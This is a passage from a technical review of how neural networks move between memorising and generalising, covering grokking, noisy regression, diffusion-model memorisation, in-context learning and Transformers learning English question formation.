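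So and colleagues also attached four random bits to every table, which the network could only memorise. With small training sets, it learned the tables and the random bits at about the same pace. With larger sets, it fitted the tables before the random bits, although the bit strings were much shorter. Early on, accuracy on the training tables was roughly equal to accuracy on new tables plus accuracy on the random bits. In this task, the network therefore memorises and generalises at the same time.

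### Does a larger network need more data?

Two studies from 2024 give opposite answers. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, found that the critical size falls as networks grow, while Zhu and colleagues found that it rises. Their experiments differ in several ways:

| | Huang and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Addition modulo 113 | Judging whether a film review is favourable |
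| Can a rule predict every label? | Yes | Probably not; accuracy reached about 87% |
| Widths compared | 32 to 64 | 16 to 256 |
| Success | Near-perfect accuracy on new pairs | About 80% accuracy on new reviews |
| Larger networks need | Fewer examples: 4,000 at width 32, 3,000 at width 64 | More examples |

Both studies measure success by accuracy rather than by finding the training-set size at which two mechanisms are equally efficient, which is how Varma and colleagues define the critical size. The definitions alone therefore don't explain the disagreement, although 80% accuracy on reviews is a much looser standard than perfect addition.

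The training procedure is a more likely cause. To make grokking appear on reviews at all, Zhu and colleagues multiplied the initial weights by ten and used a weight decay of only 0.01. They approximate the time to generalise as ln(w₀/w*)/γ, where w₀ is the initial size of the weights, w* the size at which the network generalises, and γ the rate at which weight decay shrinks them. A larger network has more weights and so a larger w₀. If w* doesn't grow in proportion, the larger network takes longer to generalise, so it would seem to need more data when the number of training steps is fixed. Zhu and colleagues caution that their simplified training may make larger networks do worse than they would in practice.

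Their own result on modular addition fits the opposite trend. A network of width 128 generalised from about 2,000 pairs, fewer than either of Huang and colleagues' networks in the table needed. For tasks with an exact rule, the evidence better supports a threshold that falls as networks get larger. The question remains open for reviews until someone repeats the comparison with ordinary initial weights.

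Huang and colleagues also found that very small networks can generalise for a different reason. A network of width 8 could not memorise 3,000 pairs. In some runs it memorised part of the set and then learned some of the rule, which raised its accuracy on both training pairs and new pairs. Its weights grew in the process, so the remaining training errors drove this learning, not weight decay. With 2,600 pairs, some networks narrower than 24 therefore generalised partly, while those of width 24 to 40 memorised every pair and did not generalise. Wider networks began to generalise again. With 4,000 or more pairs, accuracy rose steadily with width.

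When the same network also had to memorise thousands of subtractions with random answers, it needed to be about 1,570 times larger before it generalised well on addition. Huang and colleagues argue that the network must keep memorising when part of its task has no rule, so it learns addition only once it has spare capacity.

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, ask when the delay appears, a separate question from how much data a network needs. They trained Transformers on half of all pairs for division modulo a prime. Small networks generalised without a delay, even when they had enough capacity to memorise the training set. Beyond some size, networks memorised first, because added capacity speeds up memorising more than generalising. By their fitted formula, a network with twice the capacity needed to store the labels takes about 3,100 epochs to memorise random labels,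 and one with ten times the needed capacity takes about 37.

They measured the two times separately and found the network size at which the times were equal. Across ten primes, this size closely tracked the size at which every run began to show a delay, though the delay typically appeared in networks about 32% smaller than predicted.

Larger primes give more training pairs, which slow memorising. Song and Ye predicted from the smaller primes that, for primes above about 168, no network of any size would consistently memorise before it generalised. They still found consistent delays between memorising and generalising at 173, 181 and 191, so the limit was somewhat higher. At 193, 197 and 199, where the training sets contain between 18,500 and 19,700 pairs, every size they tried had at least one run in ten without a delay.

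## Noisy regression and image generators: when networks stop fitting every example

In modular addition every training label was correct, so a network could fit all of them and still learn to add. Real measurements contain random errors, and a network that reproduces every noisy label has learned those errors along with the rule, so its answers on new inputs are worse. Large networks have enough weights to fit every label, and they usually do when there are few examples. With many examples, some learn a simpler function that doesn't fit most of the errors.

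Boursier and Flammarion (2025), in *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, prove this for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, or neurons. The labels follow a linear rule with added noise,

y = β·x + noise

where x is a list of d numbers, β is a fixed list of d weights, and β·x multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. The network's output is Σⱼ aⱼ max(0, wⱼ·x), where wⱼ holds the input weights of neuron j and aⱼ is its output weight. Training starts from very small weights and lowers the square loss.

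### Neurons turn before they grow

A neuron responds only to inputs for which w·x is positive. Early in training the network's output is close to zero, so the error on each example is about equal to its label. If a is positive, gradient descent then moves the neuron's input weights in the direction of

D(w) = (1/n) Σ yₖxₖ, summed over the examples with w·xₖ > 0

and if a is negative, in the opposite direction. The movement is proportional to a, which is tiny, so the neuron barely grows. But w is tiny too, so a small movement is enough to turn it. Researchers call this early alignment.

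Suppose a and the length of w both start at 0.001, and D has length 1 and stays fixed. The neuron needs at least ln 1,000, or about 6.9, units of training time to grow a thousandfold. By then, a neuron that started at right angles to D points within about 0.1 degrees of it.

D depends on which examples the neuron responds to, so different neurons can turn in different directions. If all n inputs are at right angles, which is possible only when n is at most d, a neuron can respond to any subset of them, giving roughly 2ⁿ directions, or about a million for 20 examples. Neurons that point in many directions can fit many labels individually.

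With many examples, the noise in the labels averages out, and the directions merge if the inputs are symmetric. When x and −x are equally likely, they contribute equally to the average, because (β·x)x stays the same when x changes sign. If the coordinates are also uncorrelated and have variance 1, D is close to β/2 whichever half of the inputs the neuron responds to. Neurons with positive output weights then turn towards β, and the others turn towards −β.

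Boursier and Flammarion prove that the average gap between D and its limit is at most a constant times √(d log n / n), even for the worst direction. For d = 5, increasing the training set from 50 to 5,000 examples makes this bound about seven times smaller. Neurons that point in the same direction respond to the same examples and keep moving together, so a network of 10,000 neurons behaves like a network of two.

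### When the network ends near the least-squares line

The main theorem covers the whole of training. If n is at least of order d³ log d and the initial weights are small enough, the network very probably converges to a function with two linear pieces. One piece is the least-squares fit (the linear rule with the smallest total squared error) to the examples with β·x > 0, and the other is the least-squares fit to the remaining examples. Both estimate the same β, so together they are nearly a single linear rule.

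The result holds for networks of any width. A wide network has other weight settings that fit every label exactly, but gradient descent converges to a point where the gradient is zero and the training loss is still above zero. On new data, the trained network's error beyond the unavoidable noise shrinks in proportion to d/n, whereas for networks that fit every noisy label it typically levels off above zero or even grows.

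The proof needs inputs that are symmetric about zero, with nearly uncorrelated coordinates of about equal variance. It also excludes inputs close to the boundary where β·x = 0, and requires each neuron's output weight to start at least twice as large as its input weights. Boursier and Flammarion acknowledge that the last two conditions are artificial, and they dropped both in their experiments.

In those experiments, a network of 10,000 neurons (60,000 weights) was trained on inputs with d = 5 and label noise of variance 0.09. With small training sets, it fitted every label and had a much higher test loss than least squares. Beyond about 3,000 examples, it stopped fitting every label, and its test loss came close to the noise level. The share of neurons pointing within about 26 degrees of the least-squares direction or its opposite rose from 31% at 500 examples to 91% at 5,000.

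The network still fitted a little of the noise. With 8,000 examples, its training loss settled at about 0.082, roughly 9% below the noise variance. Some neurons that had not aligned early on later grew to fit a few individual examples.

Qiao and colleagues had proposed another reason why networks stop short of a perfect fit, which is that gradient descent with large steps cannot settle at such a solution. To test this, Boursier and Flammarion continued the 8,000-example run for four million steps while shrinking the step size from 0.01 to about 10⁻⁸. The loss stayed above 0.0815, so large steps were not the reason this network failed to fit the noise.

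There is better evidence that a threshold exists than for where it lies. With d = 10, the network stopped fitting every label at around 10,000 examples but didn't come close to least squares until around 80,000. If the threshold scales as d³ log d, doubling d from 5 to 10 would multiply it by about 11, from 3,000 to about 34,000. That lies between the two measured points, but two values of d are too few to establish a power law.

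Results were similar with the Adam optimiser and with GeLU, a smooth alternative to ReLU. Theory predicts that an infinitely wide network with a smooth activation function fits every label, but the GeLU network with 10,000 neurons did not, even with 500 examples.

### How an image generator can memorise

A diffusion model learns to recover training images from copies with random noise added. To generate a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise step by step.

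For noise with standard deviation σ, the function with the lowest possible training loss is

f(y) = Σᵢ xᵢ exp(−‖y − xᵢ‖²/2σ²) / Σᵢ exp(−‖y − xᵢ‖²/2σ²)

where y is the noisy image and the xᵢ are the training images. This is an average of the training images in which those closest to y count the most. Suppose that each image is a single pixel, the two training pixels are 0 and 1, σ is 0.1, and the noisy pixel is 0.6. The weight on 1 is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times the weight on 0, so f returns almost exactly 1. If real pixels took every value between 0 and 1 equally often, the best answer would be about 0.6.

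An image generator that fully minimised its training loss would produce only copies of its training images, unless the training set were astronomically large. It would have to learn a function shaped like a staircase, with a step between neighbouring training images. Each new training image adds a step, while the smooth function that suits real images stays the same.

### Two networks and two sets of faces

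In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) trained pairs of networks on photographs of faces to find out when networks learn the smooth function. The two networks in each pair had the same architecture, with 7.6 million weights, but shared no training images. The researchers also removed near-duplicates, then had both networks generate images from the same starting noise. This directly tests whether networks trained on different samples of data learn the same function.

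| Faces in each training set | Generated images |
|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Near-copies of each network's own training images |
| 1,000 | Similar to a training image, but distorted in places |
| 100,000 | Nearly identical between the two networks, and unlike either training set |

Every network made 1,000 passes over its training set, so extra repetition does not explain why the small sets led to copying. A different architecture and a collection of bedroom photographs gave the same pattern. With 100 bedrooms, the network pasted together patches from several training images, but with 20,000 small bedroom images, two networks agreed closely. Even with 100,000 faces, some starting noise still led two networks to different faces.

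Two networks can also give the same wrong answer, just as ten classifiers can learn the same shortcut. Kadkhodaie and colleagues tested accuracy separately on artificial images for which they could work out the best denoiser. On pictures of a disk that varied only in position, size and two brightness levels, a network trained on 100,000 images left in noise that the best denoiser would remove. This noise formed wave patterns along the disk's edge and across the background. The network's inductive bias towards such patterns helps with photographs but does some harm here. Networks also did much worse on faces whose pixels the researchers had scrambled the same way in every image, although an ideal denoiser would do equally well on scrambled and unscrambled faces.

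*A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models* (2026) offers a partial explanation for the agreement. Two separate sets of 30,000 faces have almost the same average image and the same correlations between pixels. A linear denoiser, which can use only these statistics, also gave nearly identical outputs for the two sets. Those outputs resembled the ones from the neural networks. Images closer to the linear prediction tended to agree better, but the correlation was only 0.24, so closeness to it accounts for little of the variation from image to image.

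### Copying starts later with more images

A network that can memorise its training set may still take a long time to do so. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, trained networks with four million weights on sets of 128 to 32,768 small greyscale portraits. They counted a generated image as memorised if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest.

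Image quality levelled off after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the training set. Memorisation began after about 300n steps, where n is the number of training images. The table lists when memorisation would begin by this rule for four training-set sizes.

| Training images | Good images from step | Memorisation from step |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 100,000 | 77,000 |
| 1,024 | 100,000 | 310,000 |
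| 4,096 | 100,000 | 1.2 million |
| 32,768 | 100,000 | 9.8 million |

With 1,024 training portraits, the network had copied none of them by 190,000 steps, but by 1.62 million steps 47.2% of its images were copies. This is the reverse of grokking, because the network learns the general solution first and loses it with further training. With about 330 portraits, copying begins just as the images become good, and with fewer it begins before they are good.

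With batches of 512, a network has used each image about 154,000 times by step 300n, whatever the size of the set, so repetition alone could explain the delay. Bonnaire and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with sets of up to 512 portraits, using every portrait at every step. The onset of memorisation still grew in proportion to n, so networks with larger sets needed more repetitions of each image before they copied it.

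They attribute the delay to the shape of the staircase function. Gradient descent fits smooth patterns quickly and sharp ones slowly, much as it fits patterns with large eigenvalues first in the kernel account of shortcuts. For a simplified network where only the last layer is trained, they prove that the patterns fall into two groups. The time to learn the smooth group does not depend on n, but the time to learn the group responsible for memorisation grows in proportion to n when the network is large enough.

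### Larger generators need more images

Doubling a network's width halved both times, so the training-set size at which the two times coincide barely changed between one million and 16 million weights. In other experiments, larger generators needed more images to stop copying. In *Probing Cosmology with Diffusion Models* (2026), as the training set grew from 512 to 1,024 images, the share of generated images that were new rose from 34% to 100% for the smaller network and from 17% to 84% for the larger one. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) also reports that larger networks needed more images to stop copying, both on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of churches.

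Differences in training length can reconcile these results. Bonnaire and colleagues compared networks at the step when each began to produce good images, which wider networks reach earlier. The cosmology experiment gave every network the same amount of training. Under the rule for portraits, a network trained for one million steps copies from sets of up to about 3,300 images, and doubling its width raises that limit to about 6,700.

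*Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) reports that it was hard to find a setting in which a network first generated good images and then memorised its training images within a reasonable training time. It conjectures that most practical training sets are so large that memorisation would take longer than anyone trains a network. This cannot be true of every image, since Bonnaire and colleagues cite earlier work in which Stable Diffusion and DALL·E, two widely used generators, reproduced some of their training images.

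### Known tasks and new ones

A training set can also grow in diversity while the number of examples stays fixed. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) varied diversity and the number of examples separately in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. Each task was a linear rule y = w·x + noise with its own list w of eight weights. A Transformer received up to 16 pairs of x and y from one task and had to predict y for the next x. The Transformer's weights stayed fixed during these predictions, so it had to infer the task from the pairs in its input, an ability known as in-context learning.

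The training data came from M different tasks, with new pairs every time. A network can predict well on these tasks by storing all M lists of weights and averaging them according to how well each fits the pairs so far:

ŵ = Σᵢ wᵢ exp(−Eᵢ/2σ²) / Σᵢ exp(−Eᵢ/2σ²)

Here Eᵢ is the total squared error of stored task i on those pairs, and σ² is the variance of the noise. The formula has the same form as the memorising denoiser, with tasks in place of images. It gives the lowest possible training loss but fails on tasks that are not in the store. The alternative is ridge regression, which calculates the weights from the pairs alone:

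ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

where the rows of X are the inputs so far, y lists their labels, and I is the identity matrix. This works for any task and does not need a store.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the Transformer's predictions matched those of the store. As the number of tasks grew, they moved towards ridge regression, although the store would still have given a lower training loss. The researchers then doubled and quadrupled the number of examples per task. For fewer than about 16,000 tasks, the extra examples moved the network towards the store and away from ridge regression. For more than about 33,000 tasks, they moved it towards ridge regression. More data of the same kind therefore made the network worse at new tasks below the threshold and better above it. (The experiments on English grammar vary the diversity of sentences instead.)

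The threshold rose to roughly 33,000 tasks for 16 weights per task and 66,000 for 32. It fell to between 2,000 and 4,000 for a smaller Transformer. Stronger weight decay also lowered the threshold, which would be expected if it penalises storing many tasks, but it made the predictions less accurate.

### Whether the general method lasts

Raventós and colleagues trained the smaller Transformer for up to two million steps and found that, above the threshold, it only got closer to ridge regression. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) dispute that this holds in general. Besides regression, they trained Transformers on a classification task and on one in which the network sees balls drawn from one of D urns and predicts the next colour. Even with many urns, the network slowly drifted towards using a store of known urns. Because this drift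 occurred in the urn task, it does not directly contradict the regression result.

They explain both results by a trade-off between loss and complexity. In condensed notation, the log odds in favour of the store over the general method are

γN^(1−α)ΔL − ΔC

where N is the number of training steps, ΔL is the store's advantage in loss, ΔC is its extra complexity, and γ and α are constants fitted to the network. At first N is small and complexity decides, so the general method wins. The store takes over at

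N* = (ΔC / γΔL)^(1/(1−α))

If α were 0.5, doubling ΔC would multiply this time by four. Adding tasks makes the store more complex and reduces its advantage, because a dense enough store makes almost the same predictions as the general method. If ΔC doubled and ΔL halved, the time would be 16 times as long.

Wurgaft and colleagues estimated each method's complexity by compressing its code and data with ordinary compression software. After they fitted three constants, the predicted balance between the two methods correlated with the measured one at 0.98 or higher in all three settings. They accept that N* can approach infinity, in which case the general method would persist however long training continued.

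Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained Transformers to predict sequences from K random processes, in which each state depends only on the one before, and found evidence for two thresholds in K. Below the lower threshold, a network memorised the processes without first learning the best general method, because the circuit for memorising formed sooner. Between the thresholds, the network first learned to count transitions in the current sequence, a method that works for any such process, and began to memorise only later in training. The delay grew roughly as 1/(K₂ − K)², where K₂ is the upper threshold, so halving the distance to K₂ made the delay about four times as long. Gibson and colleagues hypothesise that above K₂ the general method lasts indefinitely because the network cannot store that many processes reliably.

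Training tasks need to be varied as well as numerous. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025), the training tasks come from one region of a sphere of possible weight lists, and the test tasks come from the opposite side. Transformers solved the test tasks only when the training region extended about 120 degrees from its centre, regardless of the number of dimensions. On an ordinary sphere, such a region covers three-quarters of the surface. When the region was narrower, the networks learned a specialised method that failed on tasks outside it.

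### How more data can make a rule simpler or more complex

More data made the learned function simpler in these experiments, but more complex in the coloured-digit experiment, where networks switched from colour to shape. Both changes occur in the worked example about sending labels, where a 100-bit shortcut replaces a list of 143 labels and a 1,000-bit intended rule later replaces the shortcut. Whether the function becomes simpler or more complex depends on what the network used before, because a list of labels gets longer with every example, while a crude rule stays the same length but makes more mistakes in total.

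A network that stops fitting every example can still follow a shortcut. Cows on sand are exceptions to a rule that identifies cows by the ground, just as noisy labels are exceptions to a linear rule, and a network that ignores exceptions can ignore both. Unlike the noise, though, the cows have a pattern in common, which is their shape. Accidental correlations fade as a sample grows, as in the parity experiments, while real ones keep their size. A larger sample therefore makes the cows' shape easier to tell from noise, but it does not weaken the link between cows and grass, which is also a real correlation in the source of the data.

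Early alignment can even strengthen a shortcut. In the data x = (3y, y), where both numbers reveal the label, D points along (3, 1) for any number of examples, so neurons turn mainly towards the larger feature. If that feature has the wrong sign in 5% of a large sample, the average of yx is (2.7, 1), which still points mainly towards it.

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, prove that the neurons that matter align with a few directions in classification too, and that the number of directions does not depend on the network's width. They also trained a ResNet-18 on pairs of digits and photographs like those of Shah and colleagues. At intervals during training, they tested how well a simple classifier could use the network's last layer to label photographs paired with randomly chosen digits. The classifier did badly, and the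 network relied more on the digits towards the end of training.

Boursier and Flammarion's theorem offers no guarantee when a spurious feature closely tracks the core feature, however many training examples there are. It applies only if the covariance matrix differs from that of independent coordinates by less than 0.6, and two features with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9 give a difference of 0.9.

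## English grammar: when the learned rule is unstable

English speakers turn a statement into a yes-or-no question by moving an auxiliary verb such as *does* to the front. In "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", *does* is both the first auxiliary and the auxiliary of the main clause, so a rule based on word order and a rule based on sentence structure give the same question. The rules conflict when another clause comes between the subject and its verb.

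A second task is to change a sentence from the past tense to the present, which means choosing between a singular and a plural verb. The word-order rule makes the verb agree with the most recent noun, and the structural rule makes it agree with the subject.

| Input | Word-order rule | Structural rule |
|---|---|---|
| My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait. | Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait? | The same |
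| My unicorn who doesn't sing does move. | Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move? | Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move? |
| My zebra behind the peacock smiled. | My zebra behind the peacock smiles. | The same |
| My zebra behind the peacocks smiled. | My zebra behind the peacocks smile. | My zebra behind the peacocks smiles. |

The structural rule is the intended one, and the word-order rule is a shortcut. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained Transformers from scratch on each task, with 50 random seeds per condition in the main experiments. A small artificial grammar generated the sentences, and every training question or change of tense fitted both rules. All the networks reached 100% accuracy on new examples of the same kind. On questions where the rules conflict, a network scores 100% if it follows structure and 0% if it follows word order.

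### Why some sentences favour structure

A sentence is centre-embedded if a clause separates the subject from its verb, as in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". A sentence is right-branching if the extra clause comes at the end, as in "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait".

The training questions cannot be centre-embedded, because such questions would show which auxiliary to move. The training set can still include centre-embedded statements, because in half of its 100,000 examples the network only has to copy a statement. Qin and colleagues kept the questions fixed and varied the statements to be copied. Without centre-embedded statements, the network did not learn the structural rule with any of the 50 seeds. When all the statements were centre-embedded, the networks strongly favoured that rule.

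This effect probably arises because the networks are trained to predict every word from the words before it, including the words of the statement itself. In "My unicorn does move", *does* comes right after the noun it agrees with, so a network can predict it from the previous word. In "The dogs that do admire the newt do wait", the second *do* follows *newt* but has to agree with *dogs*, six words back. A network that relied on short word sequences would need a separate entry for every kind of intervening clause with a singular or plural subject, which makes 40 entries for 20 kinds of clause. A network that represents the sentence's structure needs only one rule, that a verb agrees with its own subject. It can also use that structure to find the main auxiliary in a question.

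When all the statements were right-branching, accuracy on the conflicting questions was about 25%, as expected from guessing among *do*, *does*, *don't* and *doesn't*. The networks were therefore not simply following word order. When 1% of the statements were centre-embedded, accuracy fell to 0% on every run. This small share may teach a network to handle a clause after the subject but be too small to make it learn the structure. When all the statements were centre-embedded, replacing 1% of them with right-branching ones made the networks much less likely to learn the structural rule.

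The tense task does not need the copying examples. A centre-embedded sentence fits both rules when the nearby noun and the subject are both singular or both plural, as in "The keys that unlock the cabinets are here". Qin and colleagues therefore varied the share of centre-embedded sentences in the task itself, keeping the total number of examples fixed. At 5%, most seeds did worse than guessing on right-branching sentences where the rules conflict, while at 50% most applied the structural rule to both kinds of sentence.

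### Runs that settle and runs that oscillate

Some networks did not keep to either rule. Their accuracy on the conflicting sentences swung up and down during training, although their in-distribution accuracy stayed at 100%. Qin and colleagues measured this instability by saving each network every 2,000 steps and averaging the change in accuracy from one saved copy to the next:

TV = (1/|T|) Σₜ |Accₜ − Accₜ₋₁|

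Here Accₜ is the accuracy on conflicting sentences at checkpoint t, |T| is the number of checkpoints, and TV stands for total variation. A run of 300,000 steps has about 150 checkpoints. If accuracy rises once from 0% to 100% and stays there, TV is about 0.7 percentage points, however sudden the rise. If accuracy changes by 30 points between each checkpoint and the next, TV is 30 points. A network that stays at 0% has a TV of zero, so the measure does not depend on whether the rule is right.

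The researchers then trained networks on five mixtures of right-branching and centre-embedded statements. Stable runs ended near 0% or 100% whatever the mixture, and the less stable a run was, the less consistently the final network applied either rule. Fewer runs oscillated when one kind of statement dominated, and most of the stable runs then followed the rule that kind favours. Even with only 10% right-branching statements, though, some stable runs ended at each extreme.

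On the original training data, every network went through a phase of following word order. Accuracy on conflicting questions fell to 0% at about the time the training loss levelled off, and only later began to rise, often with large swings. In some runs, accuracy was still swinging at the end, although the gradient descent steps had been shrinking throughout, so the final accuracy of these runs depends on when training stops.

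The swings could occur because the network contains both rules at once. Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, tested this by switching off some of a network's attention heads, the separate units of its attention mechanism, without changing any weights. One network, trained for 15,000 steps, answered 30% of conflicting questions correctly. Switching off one set of heads raised this to 100%, and switching off another set lowered it to 0%. The same method found nothing similar in untrained networks.

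Ahuja and colleagues could isolate the part of the network that followed word order after about 6,000 training steps, and the part that followed sentence structure after about 9,000, when the whole network was still right only 5% of the time. Both parts remained for the rest of training, even as the whole network moved towards the structural rule. A small shift in the balance between them could therefore change many answers, though the researchers did not test whether such shifts cause the swings.

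Ahuja and colleagues added 10,000 questions that fit only the structural rule to the 100,000 original examples. After a few thousand training steps, the network perfectly answered questions on which the structural and word-order rules disagree. The researchers tried 128 search settings but could no longer find a part of the network that followed word order.

### The same number of sentences, with more structures

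Qin and colleagues measured diversity as the number of distinct sentence structures in the training set. "My unicorn loves her rabbit" and "Your zebra eats some apples" have the same structure, so adding the second to a set that contains the first does not increase diversity. They used "complexity" to mean the presence of centre-embedded sentences.

The main test used 50,000 questions and 50,000 centre-embedded statements, and varied only how many different structures the statements had. With one structure, the training set contains 50,000 versions of it, compared with about 1,000 versions of each when there are 50.

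With fewer than five structures, training was stable but the networks did not learn a general rule. With five to 20, accuracy on conflicting questions oscillated and results differed between seeds. With 50 or more, the networks reliably settled on the structural rule.

In the first case, the networks memorised kinds of sentence rather than individual sentences. A network trained with a single statement structure formed questions correctly from sentences with that structure or a similar one. Its accuracy fell as the number of changes needed to turn the familiar structure into the new one increased, down to about 25% for the most different structures.

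This result suggests that diversity may also have helped because adding structures to the training statements makes more of the test sentences familiar. Accuracy could therefore rise even if the networks never learned a rule that extends to new structures. A test with five statement structures provides some evidence against this. Accuracy no longer depended on how much a test sentence resembled the nearest training statement, so the networks had begun to apply the rule more widely. A test at 50 or more structures would require excluding some of them from training.

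Diversity also stabilised the wrong rule. In a second experiment, 99% of the statements were right-branching and 1% were centre-embedded, a mixture that favours word order. Right-branching statements allow little variation before the verb, so Qin and colleagues varied the structures of the 500 centre-embedded ones. As diversity increased, the networks again went from stable memorisation through instability to a stable rule, in this case word order.

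| Statements in training | Distinct structures | During training | Result on conflicting questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All centre-embedded | Fewer than 5 | Stable | Right on familiar structures, near chance on very different ones |
| All centre-embedded | 5 to 20 | Unstable | Differs between seeds |
| All centre-embedded | 50 or more | Stable | Near 100% |
| 99% right-branching | Few | Stable | No general rule |
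| 99% right-branching | Intermediate | Unstable | No consistent rule |
| 99% right-branching | Many | Stable | Near 0% |

Neither stability over training nor agreement between seeds is therefore good evidence that a network has learned the intended rule. Qin and colleagues report a "rule commitment ratio", the share of runs that end with accuracy above 95% or below 5%. This ratio rises with diversity in both experiments, but in the second this is because more networks are almost always wrong.

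They did not test whether networks trained on fresh samples of sentences would follow the same rule.

### Longer training

Earlier researchers had looked for the cause in the network or the training procedure instead of the data. *Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021) found a strong preference for word order in Transformers and concluded that their success with English grammar comes mainly from very large training sets.

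In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) argued that such experiments had stopped training too soon, when in-distribution accuracy levelled off. At that point, average accuracy on the conflicting sentences was below 40% for questions and below 50% for tense. After 300,000 steps it had reached about 80%. Murty and colleagues call this delayed improvement structural grokking. In ordinary grokking, the network at first fails even on new in-distribution examples, whereas here it already gets those right and later replaces one general rule with another.

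Murty and colleagues trained networks with two to ten layers, using ten seeds for each depth, and found that networks of intermediate depth learned the structural rule most often. Weight size did not explain the difference. Weights grew during training at every depth, and the shallowest networks had the largest weights per layer but did not learn the rule.

They counted a seed as successful if its accuracy ever passed 80%, even if it later fell back, so this measure can overstate how many networks keep the structural rule. An average over seeds can also mislead, since 80% could mean that every network was right four times out of five, or that eight out of ten networks were always right and two were always wrong.

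Murty and colleagues did not vary the size of the training set. Qin and colleagues also trained for 300,000 steps, but without centre-embedded statements the network did not learn the structural rule with any seed, so training time alone cannot explain their results. They argue that the delay also depends on the data. In their account, structural grokking occurs when some sentences favour word order and others favour structure. If nearly all the sentences favour one rule, the network learns that rule without a long transition.

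### Which words the network has to predict

Ahuja and colleagues looked for the cause in the training objective, which determines which words count towards the loss. They compared five objectives on five grammar tasks, with five seeds each. Only language modelling, which trains the network to predict every word of the input and the output, gave high accuracy on the conflicting sentences in all five tasks. Its accuracy on English questions averaged about 75%, and some seeds reached 100%. Objectives that scored only the output usually did worse, though one gave perfect accuracy on three of five seeds when the network had 12 layers.

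This result fits with the effect of centre-embedded statements. A network can copy a statement word by word without knowing which noun is the subject. It needs to know the subject only to predict the statement's verbs when they first appear, and those predictions affect training only if the loss includes the input. The objective and the data may therefore both be necessary. Training networks on centre-embedded statements with an output-only loss, at each level of diversity, would test this.

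Ahuja and colleagues also asked whether the structural rule is simpler when a network has to predict the whole sentence. They wrote grammars by hand for a basic agreement task and compared their total description lengths, as in the coloured-digit experiments, but counted distinct sentence types instead of individual examples. A sentence type is a sequence of word categories, such as determiner, singular noun, verb. The table gives the description lengths as negative log-probabilities.

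| Grammar | 12 types: grammar alone | 12 types: total | 120 types: grammar alone | 120 types: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence structure | 169 | 203 | 367 | 1,006 |
| Word order | 190 | 220 | 619 | 1,235 |
| List of all the types | 281 | 311 | 4,567 | 5,141 |
| Any category can follow any other | 51 | 172 | 58 | 2,355 |

With 12 sentence types, the grammar with the shortest total description is the one that lets any category follow any other, but with 120 it is the structural grammar. Ahuja and colleagues trained networks on 50,000 sentences from each set. When the rules conflicted, networks trained on 12 types chose the right main verb about half the time, so they favoured neither rule, while those trained on 120 types were right nearly 100% of the time.

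This agrees with the finding that diversity matters at a fixed number of examples, but it does not separate diversity from complexity, because the larger set also adds relative clauses, including centre-embedded ones. Qin and colleagues' experiment is better evidence about diversity because every statement in it is centre-embedded.

The calculation also depends on counting each of the 120 sentence types once. If all 50,000 sentences counted, each type would appear about 417 times, and the encoded data would be longer by that factor. The total length would be about 267,000 for the structural grammar and 244,000 for the list of types, so the list would be the shorter description. The networks learned the structural rule anyway, which matches an ideal learner that ignores repetition but not one that compresses the whole training set with these grammars. Qin and colleagues add that the account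 does not explain why the structural rule is learned late or why results differ between random seeds.

### Later replications

Two later studies found the same split between seeds, although both share authors with *Sometimes I am a Tree*. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 79 networks on the question task that differed essentially only in their seeds. The networks fell into two clusters, one following word order and the other following structure.

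They found similar clusters in a task where a network judges whether a string of brackets is valid. The training strings fitted both a counting rule (equal numbers of opening and closing brackets) and a nesting rule (every closing bracket matches an earlier opening one). The string ")(" satisfies only the counting rule. Weight decay made the networks more consistent, but it made two-layer networks more likely to learn nesting, and one-layer and three-layer networks more likely to learn counting.

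Li and colleagues could partly predict which rule a network trained to form questions would follow, without testing it on sentences where the rules gave different answers. In 59 of the 79 networks, an early attention head focused on the main auxiliary just before the question began. These networks were more likely to follow the structural rule. However, disabling the heads barely changed the answers, so this attention pattern does not cause the networks to follow that rule.

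In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) doubled the training time to 600,000 steps and used 80 seeds per condition. Six-layer networks again clustered near 0% and 100%, and some seeds ended at 0% even when all the variable sentences favoured the structural rule. Longer training and complex data therefore do not guarantee that a network learns this rule. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the data may have lacked diversity. Most three-layer networks scored around 70% and did not split into two groups, so the clustering also depends on network size.

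In *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, DuSell and Cotterell (2025) provide a more independent test. They trained much smaller Transformers, with about 200,000 weights compared with some 18 million in the question networks of Ahuja and colleagues, and stopped when the in-distribution loss no longer improved. The networks assigned an average probability of 64.5% to the right first word of a conflicting question, with a standard deviation of 25 points across five runs. On the original tense task, they clearly favoured word order, at 91%. Results on questions therefore also vary between seeds in small networks with shorter training, but a network's preference on one task may not carry over to another.

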